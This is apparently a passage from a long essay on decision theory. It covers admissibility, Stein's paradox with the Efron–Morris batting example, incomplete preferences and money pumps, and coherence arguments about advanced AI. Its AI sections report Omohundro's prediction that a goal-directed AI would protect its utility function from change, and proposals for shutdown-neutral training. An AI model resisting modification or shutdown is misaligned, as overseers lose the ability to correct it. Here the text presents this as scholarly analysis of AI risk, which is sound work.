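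If it is wrong to use one level for all instruments, the level should change with the quality of the data. Citing work by Scott Berry and Kert Viele, Malinsky states that a coherent level must fall as the sample grows. He applies this to particle physics, where journals accept the discovery of a new particle only at a level of about 3 in 10 million, regardless of how much data the experiment has collected. His claim holds for large samples but not for very small ones. With a threshold of 2.46, the level is 2% when the hypotheses are half a standard error apart, rises to a peak of about 9% at 1.34 standard errors, and then falls. The level is low at small separations because the data can barely distinguish the hypotheses, so only an extreme reading brings the ratio to 2.46.

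Naaman proposes one repair in *Almost sure hypothesis testing and a resolution of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*. His tests use a level that falls towards zero as observations accumulate, and under mild conditions they make only finitely many errors. The level can vary without breaking the rules of classical testing. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) explain in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* that a classical test is valid only if the scientist fixes the level before any analysis, so she can't change it when the consequences of an error turn out to be different. She can still specify levels of 8.1% and 1.3% in advance.

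### Stein's paradox

Wald's theory also covers estimates. When someone estimates one quantity from a single reading with normal error, no other estimate dominates the reading itself under squared error. In 1956 Charles Stein proved that the same holds for two quantities estimated together, but that with three or more, some other estimate dominates the readings.

Let there be *p* quantities, with one reading of each. The errors are independent and have a variance of 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors over all *p* estimates. Each reading could also be the average of many measurements, if we choose the units to make its variance 1. The risk of using the readings as they stand is *p*, whatever the true values are. In 1961 Willard James and Stein published a simple estimator that does better. Let *S* be the sum of the squares of the readings. The James–Stein estimator multiplies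 every reading by

1 − (*p* − 2)/*S*.

For example, if the squares of ten readings add up to 20, the factor is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, so each estimate is 0.6 times its reading.

Shrinking helps because the readings, taken together, tend to lie too far from zero. Each error adds 1 to the expected square of its reading, so *S* is larger on average than the sum of the squared true values by *p*. To see how much to shrink, consider the factor 1 − *c*/*S* for any number *c*. An integration by parts over the normal curve gives its risk as

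*p* − [2*c*(*p* − 2) − *c*²] × E(1/*S*),

where E(1/*S*) is the expected value of 1/*S*. The estimator beats the readings whenever the bracket is positive, that is, when *c* lies between 0 and 2(*p* − 2). With one or two quantities, there is no such *c*. With three or more, the bracket is largest when *c* = *p* − 2, which is James and Stein's choice, and the risk is then *p* − (*p* − 2)² × E(1/*S*). Since 1/*S* is always positive, this is below *p* for all true values.

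If all the true values are zero, E(1/*S*) is 1/(*p* − 2), so the risk is *p* − (*p* − 2) = 2. With ten quantities, the James–Stein estimator has a risk of 2, while the plain readings have a risk of 10. The advantage shrinks as the true values move away from zero. The risk is about 6.2 if their squares add up to 10, and about 9.4 if they add up to 100.

The statistician can shrink the estimates towards any point she chooses in advance, not just zero. The quantities can also be unrelated. She could combine the weight of a bridge, the yield of a wheat field and the speed of a comet, each measured in units of its own standard error, and the estimate for the bridge would depend on the reading for the comet. By the theorem, this lowers the expected *total* error, though it may not improve the estimate of the bridge's weight.

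### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein’s Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tried the method on real data, including batting averages. A batting average is the proportion of a player's official turns at bat in which he gets a hit. They took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times by a certain date in the 1970 season, and predicted their averages for the rest of it. According to notes on the data from Swarthmore, Roberto Clemente had batted exactly 45 times by that date, and he was a presumed outlier, which is a hard test for a method that pulls every player's estimate towards the middle.

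The statistician here shrinks each average towards the players' overall mean, 0.265. Because she estimates that mean from the same data, *p* − 2 becomes *p* − 3, or 15, and the method needs at least four quantities. An average over 45 turns has a variance of about 0.265 × 0.735/45 = 0.00433, and the squared distances of the 18 averages from their mean add up to about 0.0825. The factor is therefore 1 − 15 × 0.00433/0.0825, or about 0.21, so each player's predicted average is only about a fifth as far from the mean as the observed one.

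| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.280 | 0.222 |
| Rodriguez | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.226 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.316 |

The online demonstration *Stein's Paradox* gives a total squared error of 0.077 for the early averages and 0.022 for the shrunken ones. Shrinking improved the predictions for 16 of the 18 players, and even Clemente's improved slightly. It made the prediction worse for Rodriguez, whose early average was almost exactly right.

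Efron and Morris (1977) used the example to explain the paradox to a general audience. It is a good illustration, but it makes the method look better than it often would. Professional players have similar abilities, and 45 turns at bat are few, so most of the early differences were luck. Predicting 0.265 for every player would have given a total squared error of about 0.024, almost as low as the James–Stein figure. The theorem doesn't require similar abilities, but the gain is smaller when abilities differ more.

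### A flat prior in many dimensions

Using the plain readings as estimates minimises expected loss under a flat prior, which gives every value equal weight. This prior is improper, meaning it isn't a probability distribution, so the proof that Bayes procedures with full support are admissible doesn't cover it. The readings are still admissible for one or two quantities, but not for three or more.

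In many dimensions, the flat prior puts far too much weight on distant points. With *p* quantities, the volume within a distance *r* of zero grows as the *p*th power of *r*, so with ten quantities a ball of radius 2 gets 1,024 times the weight of a ball of radius 1. If the squares of the readings add up to *S*, someone with this prior expects the squares of the true values to add up to *S* + *p*. But whatever the true values are, *S* is already higher than the sum of their squares by *p* on average. So someone with this prior thinks the true values are probably further from zero than the readings, although over many repetitions they would be nearer on average.

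A statistician with an ordinary prior would shrink the readings. If her prior for each quantity is normal with mean 0 and variance *K*, she multiplies each reading by *K*/(*K* + 1), or equivalently 1 − 1/(*K* + 1), as she would for a single reading. The James–Stein factor replaces 1/(*K* + 1) with (*p* − 2)/*S*, which has an expected value of exactly 1/(*K* + 1) under her prior. The James–Stein estimator in effect uses the readings to estimate how widely the true values are spread, an approach known as *empirical Bayes*.

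The James–Stein estimator is itself dominated. When *S* is less than *p* − 2, its factor is negative, so it turns positive readings into negative estimates. With ten quantities whose true values are all zero, this happens 37% of the time. The usual improvement is to replace negative factors with zero, which gives the "positive-part" estimator and lowers the risk for all true values. This estimator is also dominated, because the admissible estimators in this problem are smooth functions of the readings, and it has a kink where its factor reaches zero. In 1994 Peter Shao and William Strawderman constructed an estimator that dominates it.

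An estimator can dominate the plain readings without being dominated itself. In 1971 Strawderman found an ordinary prior whose Bayes estimator does this for five or more quantities. It is harder to compute than James and Stein's formula, though, and for some true values its risk is no lower.

### Useless procedures that nothing dominates

Suppose a statistician ignores the readings and announces that all ten quantities equal 7. If they do equal 7, her risk is zero. A procedure that dominated hers would also need zero risk in that state. Since any reading is possible in every state, it would have to announce 7 every time. Her procedure is therefore admissible, like the forecast of zero for heads and the policy of accepting every lot. Using the plain readings as estimates is inadmissible, but it has lower risk than her procedure whenever the true values are more than about 3.2 units from her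 guess. Most people would rather have the readings. Admissibility rules out dominated procedures, but an admissible procedure can still reflect almost any amount of bad judgement about which states are probable.

A dominated tool may also lose very little. If the ten true values are typically 10 standard errors from the point the statistician shrinks her estimates towards, the James–Stein estimator lowers her risk by less than 1%. A scientist might reasonably keep the plain averages in that case because they are easier to explain and to combine with other people's results. Dominance alone doesn't show how much a tool loses, since the same estimator removes four fifths of the risk when the true values are all at the point she shrinks towards.

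Dominance also depends on the loss function. Stein's result concerns the sum of the squared errors, so a larger error about one quantity can be offset by smaller errors about others. Someone who predicts all 18 batting averages and cares about the total error should shrink them. Rodriguez's agent cares only about Rodriguez, so his loss depends on one quantity, and no estimator dominates the plain average for him in Stein's model. He might still shrink it because he knows how major-league players usually bat, but he could not get that knowledge from Stein's theorem.

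## Incomplete preferences: a departure from expected utility that need not be dominated

Wald's theorem assumes that an agent can compare any two results once she knows the state. Suppose Clara can't. She can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to one would make her prefer it. But when a dollar is added to the egg, she still prefers neither, so she isn't indifferent.

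The example comes from *There are no coherence theorems*, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley wrote in 2023 under the name EJT. He calls Clara's attitude a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference between two options that remains when one of them is slightly improved. No utility function can represent this attitude. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, the egg and the egg plus a dollar would both have the same utility as the album. The dollar would then add no utility, but Clara prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. Her preferences therefore violate completeness.

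She can still choose if she has to, perhaps by tossing a coin. To tell a gap in her preferences from indifference, an observer must add the dollar and see whether it settles her choice. Decision theorists have doubted completeness from the start. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) counts even Savage, whose theorem assumes a complete ranking, among those who argued that rationality doesn't require one. It adds that people may fail to compare two options because the options are obscure or because working out the answer would take too much effort.

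### Two swaps and a missing dollar

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested how a gap might cost money. Clara has the egg and receives two offers:

1. She can swap the egg for the album.
2. If she does, she can swap the album for the egg, less a dollar.

Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she may make both. She then has the egg but has lost a dollar, which is strictly worse than refusing the first offer. Someone who is indifferent between the egg and the album avoids this loss by refusing the second offer, because to her the album is as good as the egg and therefore better than the egg less a dollar.

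But Clara doesn't have to make both swaps. The pizza eater paid for her own slice because she preferred that to what would happen if she declined. Clara can refuse either offer without going against any preference.

To prevent the loss, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. If Clara has given up the egg, she won't accept the egg less a dollar, so she keeps the album. He also argues that the policy never makes her act against a preference. His proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance which offers she will get, and that she can predict her own later choices.

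Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A, so she has to take C. This goes against her preferences only if she prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, so both options were worse than A. She would have foreseen this and kept A.

Mira's defence was weaker in this respect, because keeping to her plan could mean acting against a preference. Clara has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so she can keep the album without acting against a preference.

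If Clara doesn't know which offers are coming, she may lose money, but so may someone with complete preferences. That person might turn down the egg because they expect a choice between something better and something worse, and then find that both options are worse.

Thornley amended the policy after a reader pointed out a problem with gambles. Suppose Clara turns down $50 for a lottery ticket, and the ticket turns out to be worth $10. Someone then offers her $49 for it. The original policy forbids her to accept, because $49 is worse than the $50 she turned down. Under the amended policy, a refusal binds her only until she learns something new about how her gambles have turned out.

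### Passing up free money

An agent can also follow a dominated strategy without paying anyone. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats avoiding money pumps as a less demanding goal than avoiding dominated strategies. Suppose Clara can swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. If she trades only for something she prefers, she keeps the egg and misses the dollar. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* makes the same point with vegetables. Someone who won't give a mushroom for a pepper should be willing to give a pepper for two mushrooms, because both trades together would leave her a mushroom ahead.

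Thornley uses the sweetened offers to criticise the rule of never trading without a preference, but his own policy, read literally, doesn't cover them either. It permits Clara to keep the egg at the first offer, because she hasn't *previously* turned anything down.

She can avoid this problem by considering whole plans. She looks at every outcome she could reach, picks a plan whose outcome is not worse than any other, and carries it out. If there are no chance events, no step of the plan goes against her preferences, because anything she could switch to later was already available when she chose. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) bases its formal work on a rule for whole plans.

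### Gustafsson's defence of completeness

Gustafsson accepts that Chang's two offers don't force Clara to make both swaps, but tries to show that she is irrational anyway. He argues that making both swaps is irrational, since she could have done better, and he assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. The second swap isn't irrational, because what she could have had earlier no longer matters, and the egg less a dollar is not worse than the album. So the first swap must be the irrational one.

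He generalizes this into a rule of precaution, which says that an agent should keep an option rather than move to a choice between a slightly worse version of it and something the agent can't compare with it. He uses this rule to construct another series of offers in which Clara's incomplete preferences *force* her into a loss.

One of Thornley's readers found the rule hard to believe. Suppose someone has no preference between apples and bananas. Under the rule, she should keep her banana rather than move to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana, even though she could then take the apple. A small risk of picking the worse banana might decide the matter if she were indifferent between the two fruits, but her lack of preference here is not indifference.

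Thornley rejects the premise that only what can still happen matters. Gustafsson replied that this makes the policy a form of resolute choice, which he had criticised in his book. He said that when Clara decides about the second swap, she has no reason to rule out the egg less a dollar. He added that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, because complete preferences would also avoid them. This is correct, but the wish can't by itself justify completeness either, for the same reason. Gustafsson needs the premise about what can still happen, and Clara has less reason to accept it than Mira had, because she can reject it without ever choosing something she disprefers.

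### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley argues more broadly that no theorem shows that an agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. He goes through the results that people cite. The representation theorems, including one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, don't involve dominance. The Dutch book theorems and Cox's theorem constrain only credences, and the complete class theorem assumes a complete ranking. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness and so mistook the absence of cycles for a full ranking.

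If completeness fails, Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms lose their support too. Clara might prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C. This violates transitivity without forming a cycle.

Rohin Shah, whose theorem about circular trades assumed a form of completeness, replied that every theorem has the form "suppose X, then Y". He argued that an informal statement can't list every assumption, and that it is unfair to say a theorem doesn't exist because someone left one out. Another critic compared the title of Thornley's post to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because Kenneth Arrow's assumptions don't always hold. Thornley answered that people may define "coherence theorem" as they like, but that theorems meeting a looser definition no longer support the conclusion that capable agents will maximise expected utility.

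Much of this dispute is about wording. Shah and Thornley agree that money pumps count against cycles, and that no theorem derives completeness from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone. They also agree that an agent with complete and transitive preferences who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. They disagree about whether leaving out the words "with complete and transitive preferences" is a serious mistake.

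Even with those words, the statement they agree on is too strong. If Mira follows Buchak's rule, her preferences are complete and transitive, but she is dominated only in Wald's sense as long as she keeps to her plans.

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing step in a comment on Thornley's post. He said that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent could hardly object. But lacking a preference does not oblige the agent to accept every swap. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of behaviour that is incoherent but not dominated, and complained that a rock has no preferences either. Thornley answered that a rock can be described as indifferent between everything, which is a complete set of preferences.

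Clara's options depend on a fair coin toss. On heads, she can have either the egg or the album plus a dollar. On tails, she can have either the album or the egg plus a dollar. She takes the egg on heads and the album on tails. No utility function fits these choices, because the egg would need at least as much utility as the album plus a dollar, and therefore more than the album alone, and the album would need at least as much as the egg plus a dollar, and therefore more than the egg alone. Yet in neither state does she pass up an option she prefers to the one she takes, so no other strategy dominates hers.

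### Better odds without a better result

Clara's strategy still looks odd. It gives her an even chance of the egg or the album. If she had always taken the option with the dollar, she would have had the same even chance, plus a dollar either way. That seems better, although she wouldn't prefer the result in either state.

Philosophers call such cases *opaque sweetening*. In the usual version, a coin toss determines which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone adds a dollar to one box. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, compare two principles:

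- **Stochastic Dominance.** You must prefer a gamble that gives you the same chances of results you prefer. Clara should take the box with the dollar.
- **Statewise Maximality.** You may lack a preference against a gamble that is certain not to give you a result you disprefer. Clara may take either box.

Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance and rebut two standard arguments for the other principle. Neither box dominates the other in every state, so statewise dominance doesn't settle which principle is right. But if rationality requires Stochastic Dominance, Clara's choices after the coin toss were a mistake even though her strategy wasn't dominated.

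### A committee with two vetoes

The same distinction matters for an argument that incomplete preferences won't last. John Wentworth had once defended such preferences. Someone who won't swap a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, or anchovy for mushroom, need not lose anything by refusing. Wentworth showed that such an agent can be described as a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto over every trade. Financial markets are his main example, since traders with different aims don't combine into a single trader with one utility function.

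Thornley later proposed training AI systems to have gaps between being shut down earlier and later, so that they would neither resist nor seek shutdown. In response, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that Wentworth's earlier view was wrong. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and have these utilities (the full version also includes cheese and sausage):

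| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can be stuck with mushroom even when they could have got pepperoni by swapping to anchovy first.

The proposed solution is a contract. With some probability John gives up his veto, and with some probability David gives up his. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom.

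For example, suppose half the time they start with mushroom and someone offers anchovy. A quarter of the time they start with anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, and the remaining quarter they start with anchovy and get no offer. Under the contract, David always gives up his veto and John gives up his with probability one half.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
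|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Contract | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.25 | 1.75 |

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps has an incentive to complete its preferences. Only preferences without gaps would survive, and a utility function can represent those. If Wentworth and Lorell are right about markets, somebody could earn a fee by arranging the contracts.

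They present the argument as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. The argument requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely, and to think ahead when they sign the contract but ignore future offers when they trade.

The contract doesn't dominate the vetoes in every state. Under the contract, the committee sometimes gets anchovy when it starts with mushroom, and it gets pepperoni when it starts with anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. In each case one member gains and the other loses, so the committee has no preference between the contract's result and the vetoes' result. This is another case of opaque sweetening. The vetoes violate Stochastic Dominance, but they aren't a mistake if the committee only has to avoid strategies that are dominated in every state.

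Even if the vetoes are a mistake, the committee can avoid that mistake without changing its preferences. A single agent with the same gaps in her preferences could plan from the start to accept pepperoni whenever she has anchovy, and to toss a coin when someone offers her anchovy in exchange for mushroom. She could carry out this plan without acting against any preference. The loss comes from the rule of refusing every trade she doesn't strictly prefer.

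Petersen likewise denies that incomplete preferences lead an agent to follow strictly dominated strategies. His results do not depend on the size or complexity of the decision tree, and he extends them to agents who fail to foresee some events that occur. Such an agent may do badly, but Petersen attributes this to her lack of foresight, since an agent with complete preferences would make the same kind of mistake.

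### Whether the gaps close over time

Clara's policy may gradually fill in her preferences. Once she has turned down the album and kept the egg, she can't accept the album less a dollar, so she acts as if she preferred the egg to it. She may still choose either the egg or the album. Thornley concedes that after a wide enough variety of past decisions she would have to act as if her preferences were complete, though he thinks this might take a very long time or never happen. His amendment slows the process, since her past refusals no longer restrict her choices once she learns how a gamble has turned out.

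In the debate over Petersen's work, this narrowing is called "trammelling". Petersen claims his rule limits it. A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that a rule for whole plans merely does all the narrowing at the start, when the agent picks her plan.

Wald's proof can make this objection precise. Suppose a short list of utility functions describes Clara's preferences, and she prefers one plan to another when its expected utility is higher on at least one function and lower on none. If these functions replace the states in the proof, and she can toss coins to choose between plans, then any plan to which she prefers no other maximises some weighted average of the functions, which is itself a utility function. The committee's contract, for instance, maximises an average in which John's utility counts twice as much as David's.

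So if Clara plans for a whole decision tree in advance and avoids every plan she disprefers, an observer can describe what she does in that tree as maximising expected utility. But her preferences don't determine the weights, and she may act on different weights in the next tree. Similarly, a different prior fitted the minimax buyer's choices when the stakes changed. To show that Clara must use the same weights throughout, a critic would have to treat all her decisions as one large tree that she could have planned for from the start.

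### Sets of utilities and probabilities

Juan Dubra and colleagues (2001) studied von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without the completeness axiom. If an agent's preferences satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, a set of utility functions represents them, and she prefers one gamble to another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

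On this approach, an agent can prefer a gamble to a sure option without preferring any of the gamble's possible outcomes to that option. Suppose one utility function counts apples and another counts oranges. An agent can have one apple and one orange, or toss a coin for three apples or three oranges. By both functions, the coin toss is worth 1.5 and the mixed pair is worth 1, so she prefers the coin toss. But she prefers neither three apples nor three oranges to the mixed pair.

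*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom that forbids this. If you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper proves that this axiom conflicts with independence when an agent has a rich enough variety of gaps in its preferences, and argues for giving up independence. Someone who rejects completeness may therefore have to reconsider independence too, even if they don't share Mira's attitude to risk.

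Gaps can also arise from beliefs. Suppose Clara thinks the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7, and her evidence doesn't support a more exact estimate. Philosophers call such beliefs *imprecise*. In an example adapted from Adam Elga, someone offers her two bets, one after the other. The first wins her $15 if it stays dry and loses her $10 if it rains. The second wins her $15 if it rains and loses her $10 if it stays dry.

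The first bet has a positive expected value if the probability of rain is below 0.6, and the second if it is above 0.4. Each bet has a positive expected value on some of her probabilities and a negative one on others, so she may refuse either. But together the bets earn $5 whether or not it rains. If she knows that she will be offered both and refuses both, her strategy is strictly dominated. Nobody with a single probability and a utility equal to money would refuse both, since at least one of the bets has a positive expected value at any probability of rain.

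As with the egg and the album, she can avoid the loss by choosing a whole plan. She might refuse the first bet and take the second, which fits a probability of 0.65, and tomorrow treat an unrelated bet as if the probability were 0.35. The evidence may be just as vague tomorrow, and she doesn't need to settle on one number to avoid a dominated strategy.

Imprecise beliefs and incomplete tastes can be hard to separate. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) dropped completeness from the axioms of Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, whose framework combines Savage's states with lotteries of known chances. A set of expected utilities then represents the agent's preferences, but the value of a prize may vary from state to state. At least one member of the set must pair a probability with a utility function that is the same in every state. Nau needs a stronger axiom about how preferences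 in different states are related to ensure that the whole set can be made up of such pairs.

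## Whether any behaviour can be called coherent

The examples of Clara, Mira and the pizza eater stated their preferences, but an observer who sees only what an agent does has to infer its preferences, and many different ones may fit. In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that some utility function fits any behaviour at all. If so, we can't predict anything about what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

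### A utility function for every record

Suppose the observer knows what an agent would do after every possible *history*, meaning everything that has happened so far. Shah's construction awards one unit of utility whenever the agent does what it would do after that history, and nothing otherwise. The agent collects a unit at every step, so no other way of behaving does better. If some actions prolong the process, the agent might gain by departing from this behaviour once and then collecting units for longer. The observer can prevent this by awarding nothing after the first departure.

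The construction works for a robot that twitches at random and for a program that always picks the option labelled "A", though neither seems to want anything. A function that gives every history the same utility also fits them, because an agent that is indifferent between all histories can't choose badly by its own standards.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Like the pizza eater, she ends up where she started with less money, but she has not been money-pumped, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. Omohundro's agent, which pays for taxis from city to city in a circle, could likewise say that it enjoys the rides.

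### What counts as an outcome

Whether the traveller's strategy is dominated depends on what she cares about. Staying at home dominates the trip if an outcome consists only of where she is and how much money she has, but not if it also includes having seen Paris. The mathematics works in both cases, but someone has to specify the outcomes first. If outcomes are whole histories, two different courses of action never lead to the same outcome, so nobody ever returns to her starting point and the lost penny is never the only difference. Kendiukhov had the same worry about the Allais choices, where redescribing the outcomes could make any preference count as coherent.

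This limits what the observer can conclude, but some agents still choose badly by their own goals. Robert, the hospital administrator, cares only about saving lives. If he buys the liver and turns down the dialysis machine, people die whom he could have saved, even if an observer could invent a utility function that values buying livers.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Simplicity might provide that connection. A utility function that lists the right action after every history is as long as the record of behaviour it is meant to explain, whereas "it tries to win" is a short description of a chess program that also helps predict moves nobody has seen yet. On this view, coherence is a matter of degree,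 and the degree depends on the language the observer uses to describe the behaviour.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that coherence excludes no behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely, because coherence concerns an agent's internal preferences as well as its behaviour.

In one of her examples, an assistant program buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it first had for $5. If its choices come from wanting a better membership and wanting to save money, and it weighs these differently in each comparison, then it wastes money by its own standards, and either the program or its maker has a reason to change the weights. This is true even though an observer might explain the same choices by saying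 that the program likes agreeing to things.

Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agree.

She expects such repairs to leave an agent wanting much the same things as before but wasting less. It would then push harder towards whatever it wants, so she thinks becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed and rarely makes it anything like the twitching robot. Her example of an agent buying a red ball is weaker than her gym example. The agent is indifferent about buying the ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones, and she expects it to settle on a price of about twelve. But an agent with no preference across a range of prices has a preferential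 gap, as Clara did, and it can have such a gap without losing anything.

Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, an agent would reform itself only if it noticed the inconsistency, risked losing enough to bother with it, treated the loss as a reason to change, and could alter its own preferences. Grace also points out that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

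### A theorem about final positions

Wentworth and Lorell make it possible for behaviour to be incoherent by restricting what the agent's utility function can depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a process's current position and the agent's action fully determine its next position, and only the final position has value.

A policy is inconsistent between two final positions if it sometimes ends in the first when it could have reached the second, and sometimes does the reverse. An optimal policy can do this only if the two positions have the same value. So if a chain of such inconsistencies connects all the final positions, the policy is optimal only when they all have the same value. By the theorem, every other policy is optimal for some assignment of values that are not all equal.

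Omohundro's agent provides a small instance. Suppose it has one move left, and from any of three cities it can go to either of the others or stay where it is. It goes from Berkeley to San Jose, from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley. The first of these moves is optimal only if San Jose is worth at least as much as the other two cities. The other moves require the same of San Francisco and Berkeley, so all three must be equally valuable. With any other values, some policy does better. Here Berkeley is worth 10, San Jose 4 and San Francisco 0:

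| Starting city | Go round | Stay put | Always go to Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| San Jose | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| San Francisco | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If we treat the starting cities as the states, always going to Berkeley dominates both other policies. But going from Berkeley to San Jose, and from either of the other cities to Berkeley, is optimal if Berkeley and San Jose are each worth 1 and San Francisco is worth 0, so the theorem allows a lot of going back and forth. With more moves left, the proof uses backward induction. Each earlier position gets the value of the best final position the agent can reach from it, and then the same reasoning applies.

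The traveller can't defend her trip here by saying that she enjoyed it, because only her final position counts. If that position includes her money, she would have to say that she prefers to be poorer.

The theorem depends on this restriction. If earlier positions can have value too, every policy is optimal for some values that are not all equal. The same happens if each position contains a complete record of how the agent got there. Two different pasts then never lead to the same final position, so none of the agent's choices can contradict another. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. Some arrangement of charges will produce any given field, but stricter laws apply to the field in the empty space between charges. They think coherence similarly constrains an agent when it is trying to influence things far away in time or space.

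The theorem contains no uncertainty, so it can't provide probabilities, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof fails if the agent is unsure of its current position. A commenter objected that the theorem starts by assigning values to outcomes, when most coherence theorems try to derive those values from preferences. Another difficulty is that an agent with preferential gaps between all three cities might stay wherever it started without ever passing up a city it preferred. That policy is optimal only if the cities all have equal value, but the agent hasn't lost anything by its own preferences.

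### The argument about advanced AI

These authors wanted to know whether coherence has content because of an argument about artificial intelligence:

1. An advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies.
2. An agent that avoids dominated strategies behaves as if it maximises expected utility.
3. An AI that behaves in this way will pursue goals in the world, and will be dangerous if its goals differ from ours.

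Omohundro and Yudkowsky defended the prediction that an advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies. Omohundro expected that a system acting to achieve its goals would repair any habit that wasted its resources, turn its goals into an explicit utility function, and protect that function from change. Yudkowsky argued that people should not expect to catch a far more capable agent in an exploitable mistake, since it would have found the mistake first. No theorem establishes this prediction about how such systems will develop. A capable agent might also leave a mistake alone because correcting it would use more resources than it saves.

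The theorems don't fully support the step from avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility. Clara can avoid dominated strategies without a complete ranking, and Mira can do so while violating independence, as long as each keeps to her plans. Thornley therefore denies that the theorems give us reason to expect advanced AI to maximise expected utility. Bales also thinks the argument from avoiding exploitation fails, but he finds the way it fails instructive for modelling advanced systems.

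Shah objects to the last step. If any behaviour maximises some utility function, then maximising one can't be what makes an AI dangerous. He adds that the case for danger ought to hold even in a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would be irrelevant there, and it is hard to see how transitivity alone could lead to a catastrophe. Shah still worries about AI systems that pursue goals and thinks people are likely to build them, but he bases this expectation on facts about people and training rather than on a theorem.

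Defenders of the argument reply that training removes strange preferences over histories. If developers reward a system for the results it achieves later, it will learn not to waste effort by going in circles. This is a good reason to expect an AI to care about outcomes, and it supplies the premise that Shah says is missing, but that premise comes from how people train the system rather than from the coherence theorems. The commenter who criticised the toy theorem also complained that people switch between two claims. The modest claim is that *some* utility function describes an AI. The alarming claim, which needs a separate argument, is that the AI pursues the kinds of resources people care about.

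### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers have begun to measure how consistent AI systems are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked the models to choose between pairs. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and fitted a utility to each outcome.

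In the largest models, the probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. Random choices would produce cycles a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of preference are circular. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. In a separate test, the models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility only just over 60% of the time.

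The low rate of cycles is evidence of coherence in the sense that money-pump arguments require, at least for stated preferences. The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treated confident choices as a sign of it, but the models had to answer "A" or "B" even if they had no preference. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", whichever option came first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that it was indifferent between the car and $3,000. But these changes in the sum are far too large to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. Distinguishing them would take a small improvement, like Clara's extra dollar. Averaging over the two orders records both attitudes as an even split.

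The study didn't give the models a series of trades, so it can't show whether they follow dominated strategies. All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

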